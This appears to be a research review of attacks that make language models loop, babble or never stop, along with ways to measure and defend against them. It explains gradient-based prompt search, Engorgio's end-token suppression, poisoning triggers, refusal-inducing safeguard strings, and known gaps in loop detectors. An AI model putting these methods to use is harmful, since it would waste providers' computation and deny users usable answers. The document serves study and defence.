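# Attacks that degrade language model output quality, and defences against them

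## What counts as degraded output, and how is it measured?

Most research on attacking language models concerns harmful answers, such as instructions for a weapon or a stranger's private data, but other attacks aim to make the answer worthless. The attacked model repeats a phrase for pages, strings together unrelated words, or never finishes. *Degenerate output* is text that fails as language in one of these ways, whatever its topic.

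Security researchers usually class these attacks as *denial-of-service attacks*, by analogy with flooding a website until nobody can use it. The model's software may keep running normally while users cannot get what they need. The attacks can spoil answers and waste computation. These two harms often occur together, but either can occur alone, so a study that measures only one can badly misjudge the other.

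### How a model writes, and how it stops

Language models work in *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that raise the cost of running a model, describes the usual way models generate text. At step *t* the model computes a probability $p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for every token in its vocabulary, where *x* is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is everything the model has written so far. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

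Suppose the text so far is "The library opens at". The model might give "nine" a probability of 0.6, "ten" 0.25 and "noon" 0.1, and spread the remaining 0.05 over the rest of its vocabulary. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "ten" comes up a quarter of the time. Neither method revises earlier tokens, so a bad one stays in the text that the model uses to compute all later probabilities.

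An answer ends because ending is one of the options. The vocabulary includes an *end-of-sequence token*, which the user never sees, and the software stops when the model produces it. Developers also set a length limit, after which the software stops regardless. A little arithmetic gives a feel for how much depends on that one token. If it had a constant probability of 0.01 at each step, answers would average 100 tokens and practically none would reach a limit of 4,096. If an attacker pushed the probability down to 0.0001, about two answers in three would run into the limit, since 0.9999 to the power 4,096 is roughly 0.66. (In a real model the probability is far from constant. It rises when an answer is complete.)

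Generating each token takes one full pass through the model. Later tokens tend to take more computation than early ones, because the model relates each new token to all those before it. Many commercial providers bill by the token. At the $15 per million output tokens that Zhang, Wang and colleagues list for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a runaway answer of 16,384 tokens costs about 25 cents. An attacker who caused a million of these would run up a bill of about $250,000.

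### Loops, gibberish and answers that do not end

A *loop* is output in which the same token sequence repeats endlessly or until the length limit. A looping model asked when the library opens might write "The library opens at nine on weekdays, at nine on weekdays, at nine on weekdays" and continue like that for pages. The repeated unit can be as short as a comma or as long as a paragraph. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) finds that more than one mechanism inside a model can produce loops, so two loops that look alike may have different causes.

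*Gibberish* is output whose tokens have no sensible relation to one another, such as "Lantern seven quorum the beneath, salt grid Tuesday under plum." It can be any length, and it is useless even when the model ends it after a dozen words and so wastes almost no computation.

An answer made up of acceptable sentences can still be degraded if the model never produces its end-of-sequence token. For example, an answer that begins "The library opens at nine. Nine is early for some readers, who bring coffee, and coffee reached Europe through Venice, where the canals" might continue to the length limit without repeating itself, each clause following passably from the last.

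These categories overlap, because loops and gibberish are faults in what the text contains, endlessness is a fault in where it stops, and one output can have both. Most serious loops are also endless. Output can also be unacceptable as an answer without fitting any of the categories. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition Through Residual Stream Dynamics*, studied the *residual stream*, the running vector for each token to which every layer of the model adds its contribution. They recorded how it differed between attacked and normal runs, then added part of that difference to normal runs at the first layer. Average length fell from 11 tokens to 2, with no loops, and the example they print is a lone full stop. A lone full stop doesn't repeat or run on, and it is hardly long enough to be incoherent.

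### Availability, and failures that look similar

Security engineers classify attacks by which property of the system they damage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) does this in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which lists four possible objectives for attackers of generative models. An *availability breakdown* disrupts other people's "timely and consistent access" to a system's outputs or functions. An *integrity violation* makes the system misperform and produce output that suits the attacker. A *privacy compromise* extracts restricted information, and *misuse enablement* bypasses the owner's restrictions on how the system may be used.

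Degenerate output belongs mostly under availability, because a model can reply promptly to every request and still give no usable answer. NIST's wording allows this reading, since its example of a model made unusable by an attack is one that fails to generate helpful outputs. The fit is imperfect, though. When NIST mentions poisoned training data that makes a model "produce degenerate outputs" whenever a trigger word appears, it refers the reader to targeted poisoning, which it treats as an integrity attack in its account of predictive models. The classification seems to depend on intent and scope. Someone who makes a model babble only when a user mentions a rival's product is arguably violating integrity, while someone who makes it produce the same babble for every user is destroying availability.

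Degraded output is easy to distinguish from toxic output and fluent falsehoods. Toxic output, such as a racist joke, is usually well written, and people object to its meaning. A fluent falsehood, such as "The library opens at four in the morning", is also well formed and ends where it should. It misleads readers because nothing about the text looks broken.

Needless refusals are a harder case. Many services use a *safeguard*, which is either a separate model that classifies requests as safe or unsafe, or safety training in the main model. *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) describes attacks that make safeguards reject safe requests. In the main scenario, the attacker adds a short, apparently harmless string to the template that the victim's software wraps around each request, for instance through a compromised configuration file. The string makes the safeguard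 reject requests it would otherwise have passed. When the attacker could optimise the strings against the safeguard's weights, strings of about 30 characters blocked more than 97% of user requests on Llama Guard 3, a widely used safeguard model. Zhang, Xiong and Mao also fine-tuned a ChatGPT model on 20 poisoned examples, after which it refused 78% of requests.

Zhang, Xiong and Mao classify attacks that trigger refusals as denial of service, which fits the NIST definition. These attacks reduce availability without producing degenerate output, since the user receives a polite, grammatical sentence that ends where it should. A monitor for loops or nonsense would not detect them, so defenders have to count refusals separately.

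Long reasoning is the other borderline case. Current models often write pages of intermediate reasoning before they answer, and attackers can inflate that too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues classify excessive generation by whether the extra text still serves the original task and whether the process is still on a controllable path towards stopping. In *overthinking*, the model writes far too much, but the text still addresses the question and the model stops normally. For example, reasoning models have produced long, redundant deliberations over 2 + 3. In *unbounded drift*, the text no longer reliably serves the task, or the model no longer reliably moves towards stopping. Typical signs are repetitive loops, text that keeps extending itself, and chains of interaction in which the output keeps prompting more output.

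Length alone does not determine whether an output is overthinking or unbounded drift, since a 20,000-token proof can be coherent throughout and a 300-token output can be one repeated comma. Some outputs begin as overthinking and turn into drift, and the survey classifies those by the mechanism that mainly keeps them going. It describes the scheme as a conceptual abstraction that does not partition every case. For example, it lists RepetitionCurse under overthinking, although it describes the attack's effect as repetitive failures. The scheme also has no place for gibberish that stops early, because it classifies ways of wasting computation and a dozen words of nonsense waste very little. Unbounded drift therefore covers loops and endless answers well, but only part of degenerate output as a whole.

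### The attacker's routes

NIST lists four capabilities that an attacker of a generative model may have: querying the model, controlling resources it reads while running (such as a web page or document), controlling some of its training data, and controlling its parameters. These capabilities give an attacker three routes to causing degenerate output.

An attacker can work through the input, by writing a prompt, altering an image or planting text in a page that the model will read for another user. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, for example, induce loops both with slightly altered images and with strings added to written requests. An attacker can also add training examples that teach the model to answer with nonsense, usually only when a particular trigger is present. Finally, an attacker can work through the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, by publishing a tampered model,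 fine-tuning an existing one or flipping single bits where the weights are stored.

Attack routes differ in whom they harm and for how long. Attackers who type a malicious prompt into a public chatbot degrade only their own answer, and harm others only through the computing time they use. Text planted in a web page degrades the answers of other users who load that page. Poisoned data or damaged weights can affect every user until someone repairs or replaces the model.

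Planted text can also disrupt availability without producing output that looks broken. NIST describes proof-of-concept attacks in which injected instructions tell the model to complete a time-consuming task before answering, not to use its search tool, or to replace letters with look-alike characters so that later software calls fail. Another attack makes the model emit its own end marker, so the user gets an empty reply.

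### Perplexity, which can fail at both ends

The commonest numerical measure of how natural a text looks is *perplexity*, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each token:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a perplexity of 20 means that the text is as improbable, per token, as a series of draws from 20 equally likely options. The lowest possible value is 1.

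A usable perplexity test needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, because gibberish has high perplexity and loops have low perplexity. If each token of gibberish has a probability of 0.00001, the perplexity is 100,000, and almost any threshold will catch it. If each token in a loop has a probability of 0.98, the perplexity is 1/0.98, or about 1.02, which is lower than almost anything a person would write. Perplexity also tends to fall as a loop goes on. Zhang, Wang and colleagues summarise experiments in which the probability of repeating a sentence rose almost without interruption with each repetition, until it levelled off at a high value. A filter that rejects only high perplexity, on the common assumption that lower is better, would therefore rate a long loop above almost any human prose.

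Averaging perplexity over a whole text can hide both noise and repetition. Suppose one token in five is noise with a probability of 0.00001, and the other four belong to a loop and have a probability of 0.98 each. The text has no usable sentences, but its perplexity is about 10, which ordinary prose can also have, so neither an upper nor a lower limit would flag it. Computing perplexity over short stretches of text prevents the two faults from cancelling out.

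Perplexity also depends on which model supplies the probabilities. A tampered model may assign high probability to the gibberish it has learned to produce, so a separate, clean model should do the scoring. But the clean model will also give high perplexity to good text of a kind that seldom appeared in its training data, such as text in a rare language. Studies of poisoned training data still use perplexity thresholds to decide whether an attack has worked, which is reasonable when the planted response is random text.

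### Counting repetition

Loops need to be measured more directly, by looking for repeated sequences. An *n-gram* is a run of *n* consecutive tokens, and *n-gram coverage* is the share of a text's tokens that fall within occurrences of a given n-gram. In the ten-token text A B A B A B A B C D, the pair "A B" occurs four times and covers 8 tokens, so its coverage is 0.8.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues turn this into a rule for finding the unit of a loop. They take the smallest *n* for which some n-gram occurs at least twice and covers more than half of the output, counting tokens in overlapping occurrences once. In the example above, *n* = 1 fails because "A" and "B" cover only 4 tokens each. At *n* = 2, "B A" covers 6 tokens and "A B" covers 8, so the unit is "A B".

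They use the rule to line up corresponding points in successive cycles and compare the model's internal activity there. As an alarm, it could flag normal answers and miss real loops. One of the normal, unattacked answers in their paper is "Hello, hello, hello, hello, hello!" If each word and punctuation mark is one token, the comma with its following "hello" covers 8 of the 10 tokens, as in the worked example. The rule can also miss a loop that starts late. An answer with 600 good tokens followed by 500 tokens of loop has a coverage of about 45% and would not be flagged. If the same loop had continued to a limit of 4,096 tokens, coverage would have been about 85%.

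Studies of attacks more often report a *loop rate*, the share of tested outputs that contain a repetitive loop. This rate depends on how loops are detected. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues follow the approach of *Repetition Neurons* (2024), in which Tatsuya Hiraoka and Kentaro Inui count a text as repetitive if the same 10-token sequence appears three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) uses the same condition and expresses the equal spacing as $p_2 - p_1 = p_3 - p_2$, where $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the positions at which the occurrences start. It also keeps a sample only if at least 50 non-repetitive tokens come before the second occurrence. Hiraoka and Inui similarly require 50 tokens on either side of the point where repetition begins.

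These rules make sense for their original job, which was to collect clean specimens of text that starts normally and then falls into a loop. As a general test they leave gaps that anyone can work out from the definition:

- Three equally spaced occurrences within 100 tokens can be at most about 50 tokens apart. A 60-token paragraph that recurs 68 times, up to a limit of 4,096, goes undetected.
- A counter defeats the test. In "Item 41 is ready. Item 42 is ready. Item 43 is ready." any ten consecutive tokens include two numbers, and so no 10-token sequence ever recurs. (N-gram coverage does catch this one, because "is ready." covers three tokens in every five.)
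- With the 50-token requirement in place, an answer that loops from its very first word does not count.
- Gibberish scores zero.

Used alone, the three-occurrence rule can also flag legitimate output. To check that their method did not simply react to repeated words, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues asked a model to describe a picture in one sentence and then write a given one-token word exactly ten times. The rule would not flag the ten copies, because they contain the 10-token sequence only once. It would flag twelve, because the sequence then begins at the first, second and third copy, even though a user may have a good reason to ask for twelve.

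One result in the same paper illustrates the uncertainty. Under an image attack, with a rival defence switched on, the outputs of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that reads images as well as text, averaged exactly 4,096 tokens. This was the maximum allowed, so every output must have reached it. The loop rate was 76%. The other 24% either rambled to the limit without repeating or looped in a way the detector does not recognise, and we cannot tell which from the figures.

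### Length, and a second model as judge

Output length is the easiest thing to measure, but it is easy to misread because a short output can still be degraded. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested a plain length cap as a defence in eight combinations of model and attack. With the image attack on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the cap cut average length by 98%, from 4,096 tokens to 62, but the loop rate stayed at 100%. Across all eight combinations, the cap changed the loop rate only once, from 100% to 88%. The cap would save the provider most of the cost of the long outputs, but users would still get looping text.

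Average output length also depends on the token limit. The same paper allows 2,048 new tokens for one of its image-reading models, 4,096 for the others, 8,192 for text-only models and 16,384 for reasoning models, so the same endless loop looks eight times as severe on a reasoning model as on the most tightly limited one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that length is insufficient even as a measure of resource use, because the same number of tokens can take very different amounts of computation on different systems. They recommend also reporting response time, processor and memory use, and the number of requests a service can complete. These are good measures of resource use, but they don't show whether the answer was useful.

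Researchers can have a second language model read the question and the answer and grade the result, say from 1 to 10. This judge can in principle catch failures that counting misses, such as an answer that is only a full stop, an endless ramble about coffee and Venice, or repeated text with a counter in it. But a single grade lumps different failures together. A needless refusal and a page of noise may both score 1, so the judge has to be instructed to grade coherence separately from helpfulness and truth. Grades also vary with the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions, which makes scores from different studies hard to compare. Researchers who test edited models sometimes use a dedicated detector of degenerate text instead.

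The judge is also a language model, so several thousand repetitions of one phrase in its input may affect its grading. Trimming the answer first avoids this but can hide the degradation. If the loop starts at token 600 and the judge receives only the first 500 tokens, it will grade a good answer with none of the repetition in it.

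## Why do language models fall into repetition in the first place?

Language models fall into loops even without an attacker, and loop attacks exploit this tendency. The loops come partly from how the software picks tokens and partly from mechanisms inside the model that copy earlier text.

### Picking the likeliest text

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues studied repetition in GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters. They had it continue the openings of 5,000 web documents for up to 200 tokens, and counted a text as repetitive if it ended with a phrase of two or more tokens repeated at least three times.

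| Way of choosing tokens | Repetitive texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Sampling from the 40 likeliest tokens, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| Unrestricted sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Human text | 0.28% | 12.38 |

Beam search keeps several partial texts at each step and looks for the one with the highest overall probability. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely, which moves sampling towards greedy decoding. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to *p*.

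Greedy decoding and beam search look for probable text, and the perplexities show that they find text far more probable than what people write. This favours loops. Fifty loop tokens with a probability of 0.98 each have a joint probability of about 0.36, while fifty tokens of prose at the human perplexity of 12.38 have a joint probability below $10^{-54}$. People avoid the most predictable text because they leave out what the reader already knows. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that this tendency is intrinsic to language, and that larger models trained on the same next-token objective were therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

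Unrestricted sampling fails in the opposite way. Tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary are each very unlikely, but their combined probability is high enough that the software draws one fairly often. The text then drifts into gibberish, and in one example the model invented an animal called the "umidauda". Holtzman and colleagues changed the decoding rule and kept the model fixed, so their results are causal evidence that decoding affects whether a model repeats itself or produces gibberish. The results don't explain why the model gives repetitive text such high probabilities.

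### Each repetition makes another more likely

Holtzman and colleagues also noticed that a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) call this effect *self-reinforcement* and measure it in a 750-million-parameter model they trained on Wikipedia articles.

Xu and colleagues measured how repeating a sentence changes the probability a model gives to each of its tokens. They put 100 copies of each test sentence into the context and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. With the sentence "The library opens at nine.", for example, they would compare the probability of "nine" after "The library opens at" with its probability after "The library opens at nine. The library opens at". They tested 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens.

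A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens in all three collections. The average probability kept rising with further copies, even for the random strings, so the repeated text doesn't have to make sense. Sentences that started with a higher probability rose faster and ended higher. This helps explain why greedy decoding is so prone to loops, since it tends to produce the high-probability sentences that reinforce themselves most. Human writers hardly ever repeat a whole sentence immediately. In the Wikipedia training text, this happened about 0.02% of the time.

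This evidence is also causal, because Xu and colleagues inserted the copies themselves. It shows that repetition in the context makes further repetition more likely, but not which parts of the model are responsible, which they left for later work. It also suggests that an attacker may need to do little more than get the first few repetitions into the context.

### A training fix

Xu and colleagues proposed a fix called DITTO, which trains a model to make each repetition less likely than the last. They pick a sentence from the training text, repeat it until it fills the model's input of 1,536 tokens, and fine-tune the model on the result with this loss for each token:

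$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\left(1 - \left|P_n - \lambda P_{n-1}\right|\right)$$

Here $P_n$ is the probability of a token in the *n*th repetition, $P_{n-1}$ is its probability one repetition earlier, and λ sets how fast the probability should fall. With λ = 0.5, a token with a probability of 0.8 in one repetition should have 0.4 in the next and 0.2 in the one after. Half of the fine-tuning uses ordinary text, so that the model still learns to reuse names and set phrases.

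Under greedy decoding, DITTO cut the share of duplicate sentences from 14.5% to 2.9%. Perplexity on real text improved slightly, from 25.7 to 24.3, and human judges preferred DITTO's output to the original model's in 84% of comparisons. But the share of duplicate four-word sequences fell only from 44% to 22%, against 1.1% in human text. A version of *unlikelihood training*, a rival method that penalises tokens the model has already used, cut that share to 7.6%, but its continuations often had little to do with the opening text. When Xu and colleagues fed repeated sentences to models trained with the rival methods, self-reinforcement persisted.

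Two side experiments with DITTO are relevant to its use against attacks. Training on repetitive samples of only 150 tokens suppressed early repetitions, but the probability of repetition rose again in longer texts. Loop attacks often run to thousands of tokens, so the length of the training samples would matter a great deal. The other experiment used a loss that penalised a token only when its probability was too high. The model then cut the probability almost to zero after one repetition, which could block repetition that a user wants. The main tests used ordinary Wikipedia openings and news summaries, so they don't show how well DITTO would work against someone trying to cause a loop.

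### Words that many other words lead to

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, trace repetition to a property of language itself. They start from a simplified model that chooses each word by looking only at the word before it. A table of transition probabilities describes such a model completely. The following made-up language has three words:

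| Current word | → the | → library | → garden | → end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| library | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| garden | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The *inflow* of a word is the sum of its column, which is 1.8 for "the". A text that starts at "the" has a 0.9 probability of returning to it two words later. The probability that it follows the same two-word loop twice in a row, through "library" both times or "garden" both times, is 2 × (0.5 × 0.9)², or about 0.41.

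Now suppose that "library" is followed by "the" or "garden" with a probability of 0.45 each, and that "garden" is followed by "the" or "library" with the same probabilities. The inflow of "the" falls to 0.9, and the chance of a double loop falls to about 0.10.

To cover loops of every length, Fu and colleagues define a quantity they call the *average repetition probability*:

$$R = \mathrm{tr}\left(B^2(\zeta n I - B^2)^{-1}\right)$$

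*B* is the table without the end column, $\zeta n$ is the average number of words that can follow a given word, *I* is the identity matrix, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Despite its name, *R* isn't a probability and can exceed 1. It is about 4.15 for the first language and 1.01 for the second. If an attacker removed the 0.1 chance of ending from the first language and added it to "the", *R* would rise to 6. So in this model, suppressing the end-of-sequence token increases repetition as well as length. Fu and colleagues tested the reverse on a real language model by making the end token more likely. The share of text in repeated snippets fell from 92% under greedy decoding to 83%.

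They also tested a remedy based on inflow. It merges pairs such as "involved in" into single vocabulary entries, which removes the strong transition between the two words. With decoding settings tuned to give roughly human perplexity, merging left 29% of the text in repeated snippets, compared with 37% for nucleus sampling. Human raters hardly noticed a difference between the methods. On their repetition scale, where higher is better, greedy decoding scored 3.34, nucleus sampling 3.38 and merging 3.40. These gaps are surprisingly small given how repetitive greedy text was by the automatic measure.

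The account's main weakness is that its simplified model has no memory. The model is as likely to go round a loop the hundredth time as the first, so it can't reproduce the rising probabilities that Xu and colleagues measured. Fu and colleagues extend their result to general models, but they assume that the probabilities at each step differ from the fixed table by small random amounts that average zero. Self-reinforcement breaks this assumption because it keeps raising the probabilities of the repeated words. High inflow may therefore help explain why a text returns to an earlier word, but not why it then keeps repeating the same words.

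The evidence for inflow is also weaker than the evidence for self-reinforcement. Sentences with more high-inflow pairs had higher repetition scores, but that is a correlation. Merging pairs is an intervention, but it also changes the vocabulary in other ways.

### Heads that copy

To explain why a text gets stuck, researchers have looked inside models. Each layer of a transformer contains *attention heads*, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token's vector separately. Catherine Olsson and colleagues described a kind of attention head called an *induction head* in 2022, and it does almost exactly what a loop needs. Suppose the text so far is "The library opens at nine. The library". In the standard explanation, copying works like this:

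1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token's vector a record of the token before it. The vector for "opens" now carries the information that "library" came just before.
2. At the second "library", the induction head attends to earlier tokens that followed "library". The match is "opens".
3. The head copies information about "opens" to the current position, which raises the probability of "opens" as the next token.
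4. Once the software has picked "opens", the same steps favour "at", then "nine". After another full cycle there are two earlier matches to copy from.

This is useful when a text needs to repeat an unusual surname correctly. It also offers a natural explanation for self-reinforcement, since every cycle of a loop adds another match. (Prompts made of one repeated token involve a different quirk of attention, the *attention sink*, which the next section covers.)

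*Repetitions are not all alike*, by Matéo Mahaut and Francesca Franzon, suggests that copying heads often start contributing to a loop after it has begun. They prompted Pythia, a family of open research models, with the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences. With greedy decoding, 82% of these prompts led to repetition. For each looping case, they built a second prompt containing the repeated phrase twice, so that the model produced the same loop by copying.

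In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, two heads pushed towards repetition in both conditions, but in the natural loops they reached full strength only at the second cycle, when there were two copies in the context. Before that, many heads each contributed a little. Mahaut and Franzon think a natural loop may start diffusely and then trigger the copying mechanism. This part of their study is correlational, because they estimated which token each head favoured but didn't switch any heads off.

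### Neurons that respond to repetition

In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui studied neurons (the units of the feed-forward networks) in Gemma-2B, Pythia-2.8B, LLaMA-3.2-3B and a Japanese model with 1.8 billion parameters. For each model, they collected 1,000 texts that the model had generated and in which it had started to loop. They then compared each neuron's average activity over the 30 tokens before the loop began and the 30 tokens after. A small number of neurons became much more active, and the strongest of them grew more active as the loop continued. Most of these neurons were in the last layer, with a smaller cluster in the middle layers.

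The researchers then set these neurons to zero from the point where repetition began in 100 new texts. The number of looping texts fell by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, and zeroing random neurons had less effect. Perplexity on ordinary English text rose only moderately in the English models. This is good causal evidence that the neurons contribute to loops. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that the neurons account for roughly 30% of the repetition problem, but the experiment may understate their normal role. If a model has several mechanisms that can each sustain a loop, another may take over when these neurons are switched off.

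They also ran the experiment in reverse, adding 1.0 to the activity of the same neurons in 100 texts that had not looped, starting at the 51st token. The more neurons they activated, the more texts looped. In a typical case, the model finished its sentence normally and then began to copy text from before the intervention, which fits the idea that these neurons promote copying. But activating random neurons also made many texts loop, so some of the effect comes simply from disturbing the model. Activating 500 repetition neurons raised Gemma-2B's perplexity on ordinary text above 100, a sign of general damage.

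It is less clear how repetition neurons relate to induction heads. Hiraoka and Inui found that in Gemma-2B, the neurons had two peaks in the same layers as induction heads, but induction heads were most common in layer 14 of 18 and repetition neurons in layer 18. In Pythia and LLaMA, the locations of the two did not align strongly. Location alone can't show whether one affects the other. The survey by Zhang, Wang and colleagues cites a 2025 causal analysis by Doan and colleagues in which repetition neurons often act downstream of induction heads, passing on a copying signal from the heads. That would explain why the two can be in different layers.

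### Repetition features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network meant to separate them. It rewrites a model's internal vector as a sum of a few *features* from a large dictionary, where each feature ideally stands for one recognisable thing. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used existing autoencoders to look for repetition features in GPT2-small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

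To decide which layers to search, Yao and colleagues gave the models eight inputs that ended in a repeated word, such as a name written several times in a row. They measured how much each layer contributed to repeating the word rather than writing a different one. The middle and final layers contributed most, which matches where Hiraoka and Inui found repetition neurons. Yao and colleagues then amplified features in those layers one at a time, to 1.5 to 2 times their original activation. If the resulting text scored above a threshold for repetition, they classed the feature as a repetition feature.

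Yao and colleagues report that amplifying these features increased repetition, while amplifying other features by the same amount did not. This is causal evidence, but it is partly circular because they had selected the features for having that effect. Switching the features off is a more independent test, and they report that it reduced repetition without harming the models' general performance.

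The search may also have missed the beginning of the process, because inputs that already repeat a word several times tend to reveal features that respond to established repetition. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues report signals of repetition in much earlier layers, which matters for stopping loops while a model is running.

### Is repetition a fallback?

Maor Ivgi and colleagues offered another explanation in *From Loops to Oops* (2024). As Mahaut and Franzon summarise it, models fall back on repetition when they are uncertain about the next token, for instance when a question calls for a fact they can't retrieve. Smaller models tend to repeat themselves, while larger and more extensively trained models more often produce fluent falsehoods, which Ivgi and colleagues regard as a more complex fallback.

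Some evidence appears to contradict the idea that repetition starts when the model is uncertain. Mahaut and Franzon found that in natural loops, the model gave high probabilities to the repeated tokens from the first cycle, and Xu and colleagues found the strongest self-reinforcement in sentences that were probable from the start. But Mahaut and Franzon extended each prompt up to the first token of the loop before measuring, so their figures can't show whether the model was uncertain just before that. A model asked for a library's Sunday opening hours might have no good candidate for the next word and pick an earlier phrase by a narrow margin. After one or two repetitions, self-reinforcement would make the model look very confident.

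The two accounts are therefore mostly complementary, since the fallback account is about when loops start and the circuit account is about how a model produces and sustains them. They would conflict only if loops required uncertainty about facts. They don't seem to, because Xu and colleagues raised the probability of repetition just by pasting repeated text into the context, even when the text was random tokens. Uncertainty may still be a common cause of loops that start naturally.

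Researchers could test the combination by switching off repetition neurons while a model answers questions it is known to get wrong. If the model then produced fluent falsehoods instead of loops, that would suggest that it falls back on repetition by copying. If it still looped through another mechanism, the neurons would matter less than they seem to.

### Older and newer models

Nearly all of these measurements come from models released between 2019 and 2024, and the largest had 8 billion parameters. Many were base models, which developers had not trained to follow instructions. Current commercial systems are much larger and have had far more of that training, so figures such as the 74% of texts that looped under greedy decoding shouldn't be applied to them.

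Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested newer models, including Qwen3.6-27B, released in 2026. They report similar patterns of internal activity during attack-induced loops in image-reading, text-only and reasoning models, and they reduced the looping by suppressing part of that activity. This supports the general idea that loops depend on identifiable processes inside a model, but it doesn't replicate the earlier work because their method doesn't measure induction heads or repetition neurons.

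## How can a prompt or an image make a model loop or babble?

Once a model starts repeating itself, it keeps going, so an attacker's input only has to start a loop or keep the model from ending its answer. Some prompts that do this are short enough to type by hand, but in most published attacks a program searches for the prompt, and the result looks like random word fragments and punctuation.

### Searching for a prompt with gradients

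The attacker chooses a *loss*, a number that falls as the model's behaviour gets closer to what the attacker wants. To make the model answer endlessly, the attacker could use the probability of the end-of-sequence token as the loss. A program then searches for prompt tokens that make the loss as low as possible.

It can't try every combination. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{135}$ different strings of 30 tokens, and changing just one token of a given string allows nearly 960,000 alternatives. Attackers who have the model's weights can narrow this down with *gradients*, which measure how much the loss would change if an input changed slightly. A common version of the search, which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as a way to make models answer harmful requests, repeats four steps:

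1. Run the model on the current prompt and compute a gradient $g_{i,v}$ for every token *v* in the vocabulary at every position *i*. Replacing token *a* with token *b* at position *i* should change the loss by roughly $g_{i,b} - g_{i,a}$.
2. Shortlist the most promising replacements at each position.
3. Pick some of these at random, run the model on each altered prompt and measure the actual loss.
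4. Keep the best prompt and start again.

The third step is necessary because gradients describe the effect of tiny changes, and swapping one token for another is a large change, so the estimate is often wrong, though much better than guessing. *LoopLLM* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shortlists 64 replacements for each of 30 tokens and tests 128 of the resulting 1,920 candidates in each round, for up to 20 rounds. *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything* (Geiping, Stein and colleagues, 2024) tests 512 candidates per round for 500 to 3,000 rounds.

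### Keeping the model from stopping

Zhang, Wang and colleagues trace attacks that delay the end-of-sequence token back to research on translation software in 2021 and 2022, in which small changes to a sentence pushed the translation towards its maximum length. *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to modern language models and tested it on 13 open models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters.

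Their method, Engorgio, doesn't swap tokens one at a time. For every position in the prompt, and in an imagined answer that fills the rest of the length limit, it keeps a set of weights over the whole vocabulary. The model reads each position as a weighted blend of tokens, which means that the program can adjust the weights smoothly with gradients. At the end, it reads off the tokens with the highest weights. The main loss adds up the probability of stopping at every position:

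$$\mathcal{L}_{esc} = \sum_{i=1}^{S} p_i(\text{end})$$

Here *S* is the length limit and $p_i(\text{end})$ is the probability of the end-of-sequence token at position *i*. Dong and colleagues penalise this probability at every position because they can't predict where the model would stop.

The attacker can send only the prompt, which is 32 tokens long by default, and the model may not follow it with the imagined answer. A second loss therefore rewards text in which the model would have predicted each token from the ones before it, so the first 32 tokens should make the model produce the rest. Adding this loss on LLaMA-7B raised the share of outputs that reached the limit from 80% to 94%.

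The following table gives average lengths, which include the prompt, and the share of outputs that reached the limit.

| Model | Limit | Ordinary prompts | Engorgio prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B (base) | 1,024 | 819 tokens, 69% | 1,024 tokens, 100% |
| LLaMA-30B (base) | 2,048 | 622 tokens, 12% | 2,019 tokens, 95% |
| Vicuna-7B (fine-tuned) | 1,024 | 313 tokens, 0% | 789 tokens, 60% |
| Orca-7B (fine-tuned) | 1,024 | 286 tokens, 1% | 908 tokens, 86% |
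| Samantha-7B (fine-tuned) | 4,096 | 314 tokens, 2% | 3,952 tokens, 95% |

The fine-tuned models are a more informative test than the base models, because base models have not learned when an answer is finished. LLaMA-2-7B, a base model, hit the output limit on most ordinary prompts even without an attack.

Engorgio is also sensitive to temperature. The results for fine-tuned models come from a temperature of 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding. At 0.7, the share of StableLM outputs that reached the limit fell from 98% to 33%, and Samantha's fell from 90% to 24% with a limit of 1,024. Most outputs either reached the limit or were brief, such as a reply that the model didn't understand. Dong and colleagues recovered much of the effect by putting a plain request for a long answer before the string and keeping it there during the search. At 0.7, this raised StableLM's share from 33% to 83%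 and Alpaca's from 8% to 43%.

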